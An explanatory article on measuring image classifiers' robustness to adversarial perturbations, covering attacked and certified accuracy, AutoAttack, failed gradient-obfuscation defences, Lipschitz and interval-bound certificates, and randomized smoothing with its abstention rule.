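# Certified accuracy and abstention rate as measures of an image classifier's robustness to adversarial perturbation

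## Why does accuracy on ordinary test images say little about a classifier under attack?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to stay correct when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Two measures of it for image classifiers are certified accuracy, the share of images classified correctly with a proof that no small change would alter the result, and abstention rate, the share on which the classifier declines to give an answer. Both matter because a classifier can score above 90% on ordinary test images even if an attacker can make it misclassify every one of them.

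An image classifier scores a picture against each class in a fixed list and picks the class with the highest score. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts the network's weights until it labels a large collection of example pictures correctly. Developers keep a second collection, the test set, out of training. Standard accuracy is the share of these unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark, has ten classes (aeroplane, cat, ship and so on) and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes and much larger pictures.

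### Small changes and how to size them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier misclassify it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the typical case, in which the altered image looks just like the original to a person but the network assigns it to a different, incorrect class.

The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm. An image can be represented as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store 256 levels, so one level is 1/255. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length. Its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. Its ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry, ignoring sign.

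An attack's strength is meaningful only when stated with the norm used to measure it. An ℓ2 limit caps the combined size of all the changes, so the attacker can make a large change in one place or smaller changes in many. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. An ℓ∞ limit caps each value separately and sets no total. At 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, the attacker may shift all 3,072 colour values of a picture by 8 levels at once. Such a change has an ℓ2 size of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 customary in ℓ2 tests on the same dataset.

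A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make to an image, using a norm to measure the size of a change and a perturbation strength ε to set the largest size allowed. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the set of all valid images z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original image. Rotating the image or pasting a bright sticker over part of it usually produces an image outside this set, and a robustness figure for the set doesn't measure robustness to such changes.

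Papers also state what the attacker knows. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes an attacker with full knowledge of the model as white-box, one with partial knowledge as grey-box, and one with none as black-box. Evaluations of defences generally assume a white-box attacker, since a defence that works only while its design stays secret is of little use.

### Two classifiers, one score

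Suppose a classifier gives the answer g(x) for an image x whose right label is y. Standard accuracy is the share of test images with g(x) = y. True robust accuracy at strength ε is the share for which g(x + δ) = y for *every* δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so a single error anywhere in the ball of radius ε around an image makes that image count as wrong. Test images come from the same source as the training images, so standard accuracy estimates how well the classifier will do on more images of that kind, not on the worst point an attacker can reach.

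Two classifiers can have the same accuracy on ordinary images but very different accuracy under attack. In a toy example, each picture is just two numbers, u and v. Pictures of class A are at (1, 0.1), pictures of class B are at (−1, −0.1), and 5 in every 100 have the wrong label. One classifier looks only at u and answers A when it is positive and B otherwise. The other applies the same rule to v. Both score 95%. But the decision boundary, the line where the answer flips, is at distance 1 from every picture for the first classifier and only 0.1 for the second. If an attacker can move each picture by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5, the first still scores 95% and the second scores zero. More test pictures wouldn't reveal this difference, because each would be at one of the same two points, where both classifiers give the same answer.

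Ordinary variation between pictures, such as camera noise, rarely pushes one over a boundary that close. It would in two dimensions, but images have thousands, so a random change points almost entirely in directions that don't bring the picture closer to the boundary. A random change of ℓ2 length 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 picture moves it towards any given flat boundary by only about 0.5/√3072, or 0.009. A picture at distance 0.1 is about eleven times further away than that. So a classifier can be very stable under random noise of a given size and still fail under an aimed change of the same size.

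A two-class linear classifier sign(wᵀx + b) has a flat decision boundary. The distance from an input x to that boundary is |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖₂, and no ℓ2 change shorter than that can alter the answer. Neural networks have curved, complicated boundaries with no such formula, so measuring their robustness is a research problem.

Cases like the toy example also occur in practice. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with a common set of attacks. In April 2026, its list for CIFAR-10, under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, included an ordinary undefended network with 94.78% standard accuracy and 0.0% under attack. The leading entry, a large network from the ICML 2024 conference, had 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% under attack. A network from a 2020 paper on a defence called Jacobian adversarial regularization had slightly higher standard accuracy than the leader, at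 93.79%, but only 0.26% under attack.

Standard accuracy can rank a less robust classifier above a more robust one. The most successful defence, adversarial training, lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The developer generates perturbed images during training and teaches the network to label those correctly too. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged results for 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 and found 87.49% standard accuracy and 53.44% accuracy under attack. Their standard accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points below that of the same architecture, or a similar one, without adversarial training.

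Standard accuracy is also an unreliable guide for choosing between defended models. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares low-compute versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. At perturbation strength 12/255, one version scored 80.23% on ordinary images but 0.00% under attack, while another scored 71.12% on ordinary images and 32.13% under attack.

### How an attack yields a number

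Attacked accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a particular attack. For each image that the classifier labels correctly, the tester uses the attack to search for a misclassified image among the perturbed versions that the threat model allows. If the search finds one, the original image no longer counts as correct.

The search normally follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the classifier's loss (a number that is large when the classifier does badly) fastest. The simplest attack takes one step of size ε. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller ones:

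x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η ∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾) )

Here L is the loss, η is the step size, and P moves the image back to the nearest point of the allowed set whenever a step has left it. For ℓ∞ attacks, the sign of the gradient usually replaces the gradient.

If the search finds a misclassified picture, the classifier is not robust at that image. But such a picture may exist even when the search finds none. The images that survive the attack therefore include all the truly robust ones, plus any for which the search missed a misclassified picture. This makes attacked accuracy an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the attack itself doesn't show how loose that bound is.

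Accuracy measured under an attack can be far higher than a classifier's true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein illustrate this with a classifier whose scores are all multiplied by 1,000. Its answers stay the same, so its true robustness does too. But the standard loss for PGD, cross-entropy, depends on probabilities computed from the scores. With huge scores, the computer rounds the top class's probability to exactly 1, the gradient becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. They found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% standard accuracy. An improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the same algorithm with a loss unaffected by rescaling lowered it to about 41%.

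Their remedy was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings:

- Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with the rescaling-proof loss.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the answer.
- Square Attack uses random search and no gradients, so a useless gradient does not hinder it.

An image counts as lost if any of the four attacks succeeds. This rule matters because different attacks succeed on different images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) includes a face classifier trained with a privacy defence, with 95.0% test accuracy. At ε = 0.031, its accuracy is 88.8% under Square Attack alone, 16.9% under FAB, 0.9% under each version of PGD, and 0% under all four together. Testing with only Square Attack would have made the network look very robust.

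The gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack is often much smaller. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list an adversarially trained ImageNet model, Swin-L, with 79.7% standard accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, its accuracy falls to 63.9% under a 100-step PGD attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

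*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard tool, and RobustBench uses it to rank its entries. But Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for any new defence and said it was not the ultimate attack. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each model, and for several entries this is below the AutoAttack figure. One model drops from 18.50% to 7.40% when the attack is run for longer and repeated. Another drops from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker also tries perturbations computed on the network it was built from. A third would lead the table with its AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%, but an attack that works around its unusual internal operation lowers this to 73.10%, which puts it second.

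### Defences that later failed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the misclassified images nearby. Some defences passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so that each gradient the attacker computed was different, or ran such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

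These defences were easy to circumvent. A cleaning step leaves the image nearly unchanged, so the attackers treated it as doing nothing, but only when computing gradients. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences and partially defeated the seventh, each within the threat model that its own paper had chosen. Four were left with 0% accuracy. Adversarial training was the main defence to withstand attack, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031.

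Two years later, papers still overstated accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers and obtained a lower accuracy than reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. In the worst case, accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, fell from a reported 64.25% to 0.00%. In some of these papers, researchers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences, so carelessness does not fully explain the overestimates.

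In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) concludes from their work that an attacker does best to design each attack by hand for the specific defence. A standard suite of attacks may therefore miss a new defence's weakness, because the attack that breaks it may not have been invented yet.

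This record reflects an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe. One working attack is enough to break a defence, but the defender must show that no attack can succeed, and no number of failed attacks proves that. Cohen and colleagues call the resulting exchange of defences and attacks a "cat-and-mouse game". To escape it, researchers turned to classifiers whose answer they can prove stays the same throughout a region around the image.

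A proof gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. For one small network on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 list, verification at a perturbation size of 8/255 proves 32.24% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack leaves 32.64% of the test images correctly classified, so the true figure lies within a 0.4-point range. However, the network's standard accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the undefended network, which an attacker can defeat every time.

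## How is certified accuracy defined, and what does a certificate prove?

A certificate is a proof that a classifier g gives the same answer for an image x and for every altered version of it within a stated distance. That distance is the image's certified radius, R(x). If R(x) = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 0.5, including changes nobody has tried.

Certified accuracy at radius r adds these proofs up over a test set. For n images x₁, …, xₙ with right labels y₁, …, yₙ,

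CA(r) = (1/n) · #{ i : g(xᵢ) = yᵢ and R(xᵢ) ≥ r }

where # counts the images that meet both conditions. A right answer with too small a radius doesn't count, and neither does a wrong answer with a large one.

For example, a classifier might label eight of ten test images correctly, with certified radii of 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, and get the other two wrong, with certified radii of 0.8 and 0.2.

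| Radius r | Radii of the correct images that count | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all eight | 80% |
| 0.25 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 10% |

At r = 0, certified accuracy equals standard accuracy, because a ball of radius 0 contains only the image itself. As r increases, the curve can only fall or stay level, because a proof that covers every change of size up to 0.5 also covers every change of size up to 0.25. Here the curve starts at 80%, drops by ten points each time r passes the radius of a correct image, and is zero beyond 1.2. A certified accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without its radius.

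### Between a proof and an attack

For one classifier, one test set and one threat model, with r set to the perturbation strength ε, four measures always come in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ standard accuracy

The proof goes image by image.

- If an image counts towards certified accuracy, the classifier labels it correctly and a proof rules out any other answer within ε. So the classifier is truly robust there.
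- If the classifier is truly robust at an image, no misclassified version exists within ε. No attack can find one, so the image survives.
- If an image survives the attack, the classifier labelled the original correctly, since the tester counts any other image as lost from the start.

The order may not hold if a paper certifies and attacks under different conditions, for example by certifying a few hundred images but attacking the full test set, or by certifying in ℓ2 but attacking in ℓ∞.

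Attacked accuracy is lower than standard accuracy by the share of images that the network classifies correctly until the attack finds a perturbed version that it misclassifies. True robust accuracy is lower still if such versions exist for other images but the attack missed them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small network for handwritten digits. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points on a picture of an eight, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same region found a picture that the network classified as a two.

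The last gap, between true robust accuracy and certified accuracy, consists of images at which the classifier is robust but the method can't prove it. When an image survives the attack but has no certificate, the tester usually can't tell whether the classifier is robust there or the attack just failed to find an adversarial perturbation.

Gowal and colleagues also report most of the values in the chain for one CIFAR-10 network, under ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. The network labelled 70.16% of ordinary test images correctly and 54.91% under a PGD attack. A slow verifier based on an optimisation solver proved robustness for 50.02%, and a much faster check, interval bound propagation, proved it for 44.12%. The attack therefore caused the network to mislabel about 15% of the images that it had otherwise labelled correctly, and true robust accuracy lies between 50.02% and 54.91%. With interval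 bound propagation alone, the gap between proof and attack would be almost 11 points. More than half of that gap comes from the nearly 6% of images that the solver proved robust but the faster check could not certify.

### Exact and conservative certification

Cohen and colleagues divide certification methods into exact and conservative ones. Given a classifier, an image and a radius, an exact method reports whether any change within the radius alters the answer. A conservative method either proves that there is no such change or declines to certify, and it may decline even when there is none. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, express the difference through two properties of a radius. It is sound if no change within it alters the answer, and complete if going any further lets in a change that does. An exact method delivers both, a conservative one only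 soundness. (Randomized smoothing, which certifies by sampling noisy copies of the image, also carries a small permitted chance that a certificate is unsound.)

For a two-class linear classifier, the distance from an input to the flat decision boundary is an exact certificate. Exact certificates are far harder to compute for neural networks. Most of these networks contain ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For such networks, deciding whether a perturbation within a given size can change the predicted class is NP-complete, and the known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

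Exact verifiers have become faster, but they are still slow enough to limit what researchers can report. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran a leading verifier for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Verifying the CIFAR-10 networks they had selected from one training method, at ℓ∞ 2/255, took 1,311 hours in total. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change their comparison of methods, which suggests that most of the extra time went on images the verifier could not settle even with the longer limit.

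A time limit also makes an exact method conservative. Gowal and colleagues gave their solver ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a looser method, and if that failed too, they counted the image as vulnerable to attack. For one small network on MNIST, the time limit affected at most 58 of 10,000 images, so the effect was small. For large networks, or networks not trained to be verifiable, the limit can leave no images certified.

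So a classifier may still be robust at an image that has no certificate. Adversarial training produces the clearest cases. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that adversarially trained networks resist attacks well, yet verifiers can't certify them in a reasonable time despite years of progress. In the 2018 experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 57.99% accuracy under PGD at 2/255, about three points more than the interval-trained network described above, but the verifier proved nothing useful about it within the time limit. The adversarially trained network therefore ranks below the other on certified accuracy, which may have little to do with how many images an attacker could actually make it misclassify.

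Conversely, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a linear classifier is trivially certifiable but may still be fragile, because its exact radii can all be tiny. For example, a simple formula certifies every picture for the toy classifier that used only v, but the radius is only 0.1.

### A certificate from the gap between scores

One way to certify a network is to limit how fast its scores can change. Let F(x) be the list of class scores that the network computes for x. F is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2 if

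‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖δ‖₂ for every x and every δ.

When L = 1, moving the image by 0.1 moves the list of scores by at most 0.1.

Suppose such a network gives its top class a score 0.3 above the runner-up. To change the answer, an attacker has to close that gap. The shortest way to do so lowers the top score by 0.15, raises the runner-up by 0.15 and leaves every other score alone. (Lowering the top score alone would take a move of 0.3.) The list of scores then moves by √(0.15² + 0.15²), or 0.212. Since the scores can't move further than the image does, no change shorter than 0.212 can alter the answer. In general, if M(x) is the gap between the top two scores,

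R(x) = M(x) / (√2 · L)

Researchers usually report this kind of certificate at a few fixed radii. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) uses 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255, which are roughly 0.141, 0.282, 0.424 and 1. An image with a gap of 0.3 is certified at 36/255 but not at the other three radii. It would need a gap of about 0.6 to be certified at 108/255.

Once L is known, the certificate takes almost no computation, because the scores come from one run of the network. Finding a useful L is harder. A network is a chain of layers, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid constant for the whole network. A ReLU layer has constant 1. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The product tends to be huge in an ordinary network. If ten layers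 each have a constant of 2, the product is 1,024, and the gap of 0.3 then certifies a radius of only 0.0002.

Designers therefore build the limit into the network. For example, they may divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value or keep it orthogonal, so that it doesn't stretch vectors. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network. Brau and colleagues warn that if training ignores the gap between scores, the certified radii will be correct but close to zero.

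Rescaling the scores can make PGD miss adversarial examples, but it does not change this certificate, because multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies both M(x) and L by 1,000.

This certificate is conservative because L bounds how fast the scores can change for any image and in any direction. Near a particular image the scores may change much more slowly, so the closest misclassified image may be much farther away than 0.212. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, a 2024 paper that relies on such networks, therefore calls certified accuracy an "efficient, yet conservative, proxy" for robust accuracy.

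### A certificate from intervals

Interval bound propagation suits ℓ∞ threat models, because a separate limit on each colour value is already an interval. The method replaces every number in the network's calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it, and carries the intervals forward layer by layer. For a layer that computes Wz + b, let μ be the list of interval centres and ρ the list of half-widths. The new intervals have

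centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|ρ

where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. For a ReLU layer, the method applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval. After the last layer every class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

A tiny network shows how this works. It takes two pixel values, p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, and computes

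a = ReLU(p + q), b = ReLU(p − q)

cat score = a + b, dog score = a + 0.1

For the original picture, a is 1.0 and b is 0.4, so the scores are 1.4 for cat and 1.1 for dog, and the network outputs "cat". Each pixel value can now change by up to ε.

| Quantity | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| q | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| a | 0.92 to 1.08 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
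| b | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| cat score | 1.24 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.80 |
| dog score | 1.02 to 1.18 | 0.90 to 1.30 |

At ε = 0.04, the cat score is at least 1.24 and the dog score is at most 1.18, so the method certifies the picture. At ε = 0.10, the intervals for the two scores overlap, so the method does not certify it.

Yet the network is robust at ε = 0.10. The cat score reaches 1.00 only if a is 0.80, and the dog score reaches 1.30 only if a is 1.20. No picture can have both values of a, but the intervals don't capture that both scores depend on the same a. The cat score minus the dog score is b − 0.1, and b is at least 0.20, so the cat score always leads by at least 0.1. The answer becomes vulnerable only when ε reaches 0.15.

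Gowal and colleagues recover some of this loss by computing the interval for the difference between two scores directly, instead of for each score separately. This is enough to certify the picture at ε = 0.10 in the tiny network, but it reduces the loss only at the last layer. In a deeper network, the intervals also do not account for how the units in earlier layers vary together, and as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains, the bounds widen and often become vacuous.

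The interval method is crude, but it takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. This makes it fast enough to use during training, where the network can adapt to it. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, intervals alone certified 91.79% of test images for an interval-trained network, and the solver certified 91.95%. How loose a certification method is therefore depends a good deal on whether the network was trained with it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places intervals at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

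A check of this kind gives only a yes-or-no result for a given ε, which is enough to calculate certified accuracy at that radius. To approximate the radius R(x) itself, the tester can repeat the check, raising ε after each success and lowering it after each failure.

### What a certificate leaves unproved

A certificate proves that a classifier's answer is stable, but not that it is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. Among the ten images in the example, five have a certified radius of at least 0.5, and the classifier gets one of those five wrong. Certified accuracy at that radius counts only the other four, which is possible because the test set has labels. Someone using the classifier on a new image can see the radius but has no label to check the answer against. Certifying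 correctness would require the right label at the moment of use, and no current method comes close to supplying that.

The proof also covers only the changes in its threat model. Cohen and colleagues describe certified defences as provably robust to "certain kinds of adversarial perturbations", and a certificate in one norm may guarantee little in another. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the ℓ2 radius of 0.212 covers an equal shift of every colour value only up to 0.212/√3072, or 0.0038 per value. This is slightly less than one level, so an attacker who may shift every value by one level is outside the guarantee. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers every ℓ2 change up to only 8/255, or 0.031, because no single value can change by more than the ℓ2 size of the whole change. Rotations and stickers generally fall outside both certificates.

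Rounding errors can also make a certificate false. The proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers store them to limited precision, so the computed radius can be slightly too large. Jin and colleagues searched for altered inputs just inside the computed radius that changed the classifier's answer. When they measured the size of each change with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, they succeeded in more than half of their trials with random linear classifiers and on up to 15% of MNIST images for a neural network. The success rates were lower but not zero when they also allowed for rounding in that measurement. They propose computing the radius with intervals whose ends always round outwards. Subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't a safe fix, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations.

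How much this matters in practice depends on who made the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a Lipschitz certifier whose calculations were exact and formally verified, and still found false certificates. For three normally trained networks, they appeared only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii for which people use these networks.

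Murray then altered the weights of the MNIST network to add a million to each value in its last hidden layer and cancel the addition in the next step. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but greatly magnifies the rounding errors. The altered network's standard accuracy was 98.33%, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same alteration to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of all those issued. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss cases. Murray's remedy requires the gap between scores to exceed the usual threshold by a proven bound on the rounding error, so it certifies fewer images.

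## How does randomized smoothing certify a prediction, and when does it abstain?

Randomized smoothing builds a second classifier from a network's predictions on noisy copies of an image, and certifies that classifier rather than the network itself. Because the method needs only the network's predictions, the network can have any size or design. Lipschitz and interval certificates, by contrast, require tracing the network's calculation layer by layer, which gets harder as the network grows. When Cohen and colleagues published their version in 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet images.

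### The smoothed classifier

The original network is the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to give for a noisy copy of the image:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ν) = c ), where ν ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here ν is a list of random numbers, one for each colour value, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. If f labels 70% of noisy copies "cat" and 30% "dog", g returns "cat", even if f labels the clean picture "dog".

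The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.25, the noise on each colour value has a standard deviation of about 64 on the 0–255 scale, and the noise on a whole CIFAR-10 picture has an ℓ2 length of about 13.9. An attacker's change shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the share of "cat" answers can change.

A network trained only on clean pictures usually classifies noisy ones badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on pictures with Gaussian noise added. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing had a certified accuracy at radius 0 of 63.4% with noise in training and 8.4% without it.

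### The theorem

Let A be the class that f returns most often for noisy copies of x, and let pA be its probability. Let pB be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g(x + δ) = A for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. So Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, and Φ⁻¹ is negative for any probability below one half. The theorem also holds if pA is a lower bound on the leading class's probability and pB is an upper bound on every other class's probability, provided pA is at least pB.

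For σ = 0.25, pA = 0.80 and pB = 0.10, the radius is 0.125 × (0.842 + 1.282), or about 0.27. If the runner-up class instead has all of the remaining 20% probability, then pB = 1 − pA, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), and the radius falls to 0.21.

The theorem assumes nothing about f and doesn't involve the number of pixels. The certified radius can still grow with the size of the picture, because larger pictures tolerate more noise. If f first averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, it halves the noise, so a classifier for pictures of twice the width and height can use twice the σ and certify twice the radius.

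### Why the radius has this form

For simplicity, suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and an attacker adds a change δ of length d to x. Then g still returns A if f returns A for more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. We know only that f returns A for a share pA of the noisy copies of x. The proof therefore uses the worst possible f, which matches this share around x but returns A as rarely as possible around x + δ.

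To find the worst f, we compare how likely each noisy picture is to arise from x + δ with how likely it is to arise from x. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of these likelihoods depends only on how far the picture lies in the direction of δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, the worst f returns A where this ratio is lowest and B everywhere else. The region where it returns A has probability pA under noise around x. The boundary of this region is flat and perpendicular to δ, so the worst f is a linear classifier.

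Measured along δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For A to have the share pA, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x. The attacker's change brings the picture closer to it by d, which leaves A with the share

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ )

This is above one half exactly when d < σΦ⁻¹(pA). Any other f with the same pA does at least as well.

With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.95, the boundary lies 0.411 from x. At worst, a change of length 0.2 lowers A's share to 80%, and a change of length 0.4 lowers it to 51.8%. For changes longer than 0.411, the worst f gives B the majority.

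With more classes, the proof also shows that the share of any rival can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The radius R is the distance d at which this upper bound equals the lower bound on A's share.

### How tight the bound is

Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for smoothing with Gaussian noise, using inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much a calculation can reveal about any one person's data. They used it to train the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. Li and colleagues then obtained a larger radius using information theory. Both guarantees are loose, meaning that g is always more robust than they indicate. At σ = 0.25, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, the Lecuyer formula gives a radius of about 0.12, the theorem above gives 0.41, and the radius from Li and colleagues lies between the two.

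The 2019 radius R is the largest that can be certified without knowing more about the base classifier f than pA and pB. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has exactly these probabilities around x, but whose smoothed version does not predict A at the perturbed input.

The network at hand may have no adversarial perturbation just beyond R. For a two-class linear f, g and f are the same classifier and R is the true distance to the boundary, but for other base classifiers R can be far too small. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, in which f returns B between −0.64 and 0.64 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, about 52% of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so g returns A with a certified radius of only 0.06. The noise falls inside the interval most often at x = 0, so A has an even larger share at every other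 point. Therefore g returns A everywhere, and no perturbation of any size can change its prediction.

### PREDICT: finding the answer

For a neural network, nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly, or even g(x), so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by running f on copies of the image with random noise added. One of their two algorithms, PREDICT, takes the image, the noise level σ, a number of samples n and a failure probability α, and returns an answer without a radius.

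1. Run f on n noisy copies of the image and count how often it returns each class.
2. Take the two classes with the highest counts, nA and nB.
3. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have split these nA + nB answers so unevenly. The test is a two-sided binomial test: it gives the probability, or p-value, of a split at least this uneven in either direction.
4. If the p-value is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

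With n = 100 and α = 0.001, a split of 70 to 30 has a p-value of about 0.00008, so PREDICT returns the leading class. A split of 60 to 40 has a p-value of about 0.057, which is above α, so PREDICT abstains. This is sampling abstention, which happens when the noisy samples are not enough to establish which class is most likely under noise.

PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. Such an error requires a class that is not the most probable one to lead by enough to pass the test, and a theorem by Hung and Fithian limits how often this can happen. The bound does not cover whether g(x) is the correct label, so if g misclassifies an image, PREDICT will usually return the same wrong class.

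A smaller α makes such mismatches rarer but causes more abstention. A larger n reduces abstention at the same α, because the same percentage lead is stronger evidence in a larger sample.

### CERTIFY: finding a radius

CERTIFY needs an estimate of pA as well as the leading class. It draws two separate samples.

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, n₀, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the leader. Cohen and colleagues used n₀ = 100.
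2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how often it returns the guessed class.
3. Turn this count into a lower bound on the class's true probability, p_low, that holds with confidence 1 − α.
4. If p_low is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

Randomized smoothing estimates the leading class's probability from fresh noisy copies of the image because that class may have led in the first sample partly by chance. Reusing the first sample would bias the estimate upward.

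Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If f returned the guessed class k times out of n, p_low is the probability of that class at which a count of k or more would have a chance of exactly α. If the true probability were below p_low, the chance of a count of k or more would be less than α.

CERTIFY sets pB to 1 − p_low instead of estimating it. This treats all other answers as if they were one class, so CERTIFY can use the shorter formula. The values in the table come from this formula with σ = 0.25, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

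| Count for the guessed class | p_low | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | radius 0.95 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | radius 0.57 |
| 95,000 | 0.948 | radius 0.41 |
| 80,000 | 0.796 | radius 0.21 |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | radius 0.06 |
| 50,400 | 0.499 | abstains |

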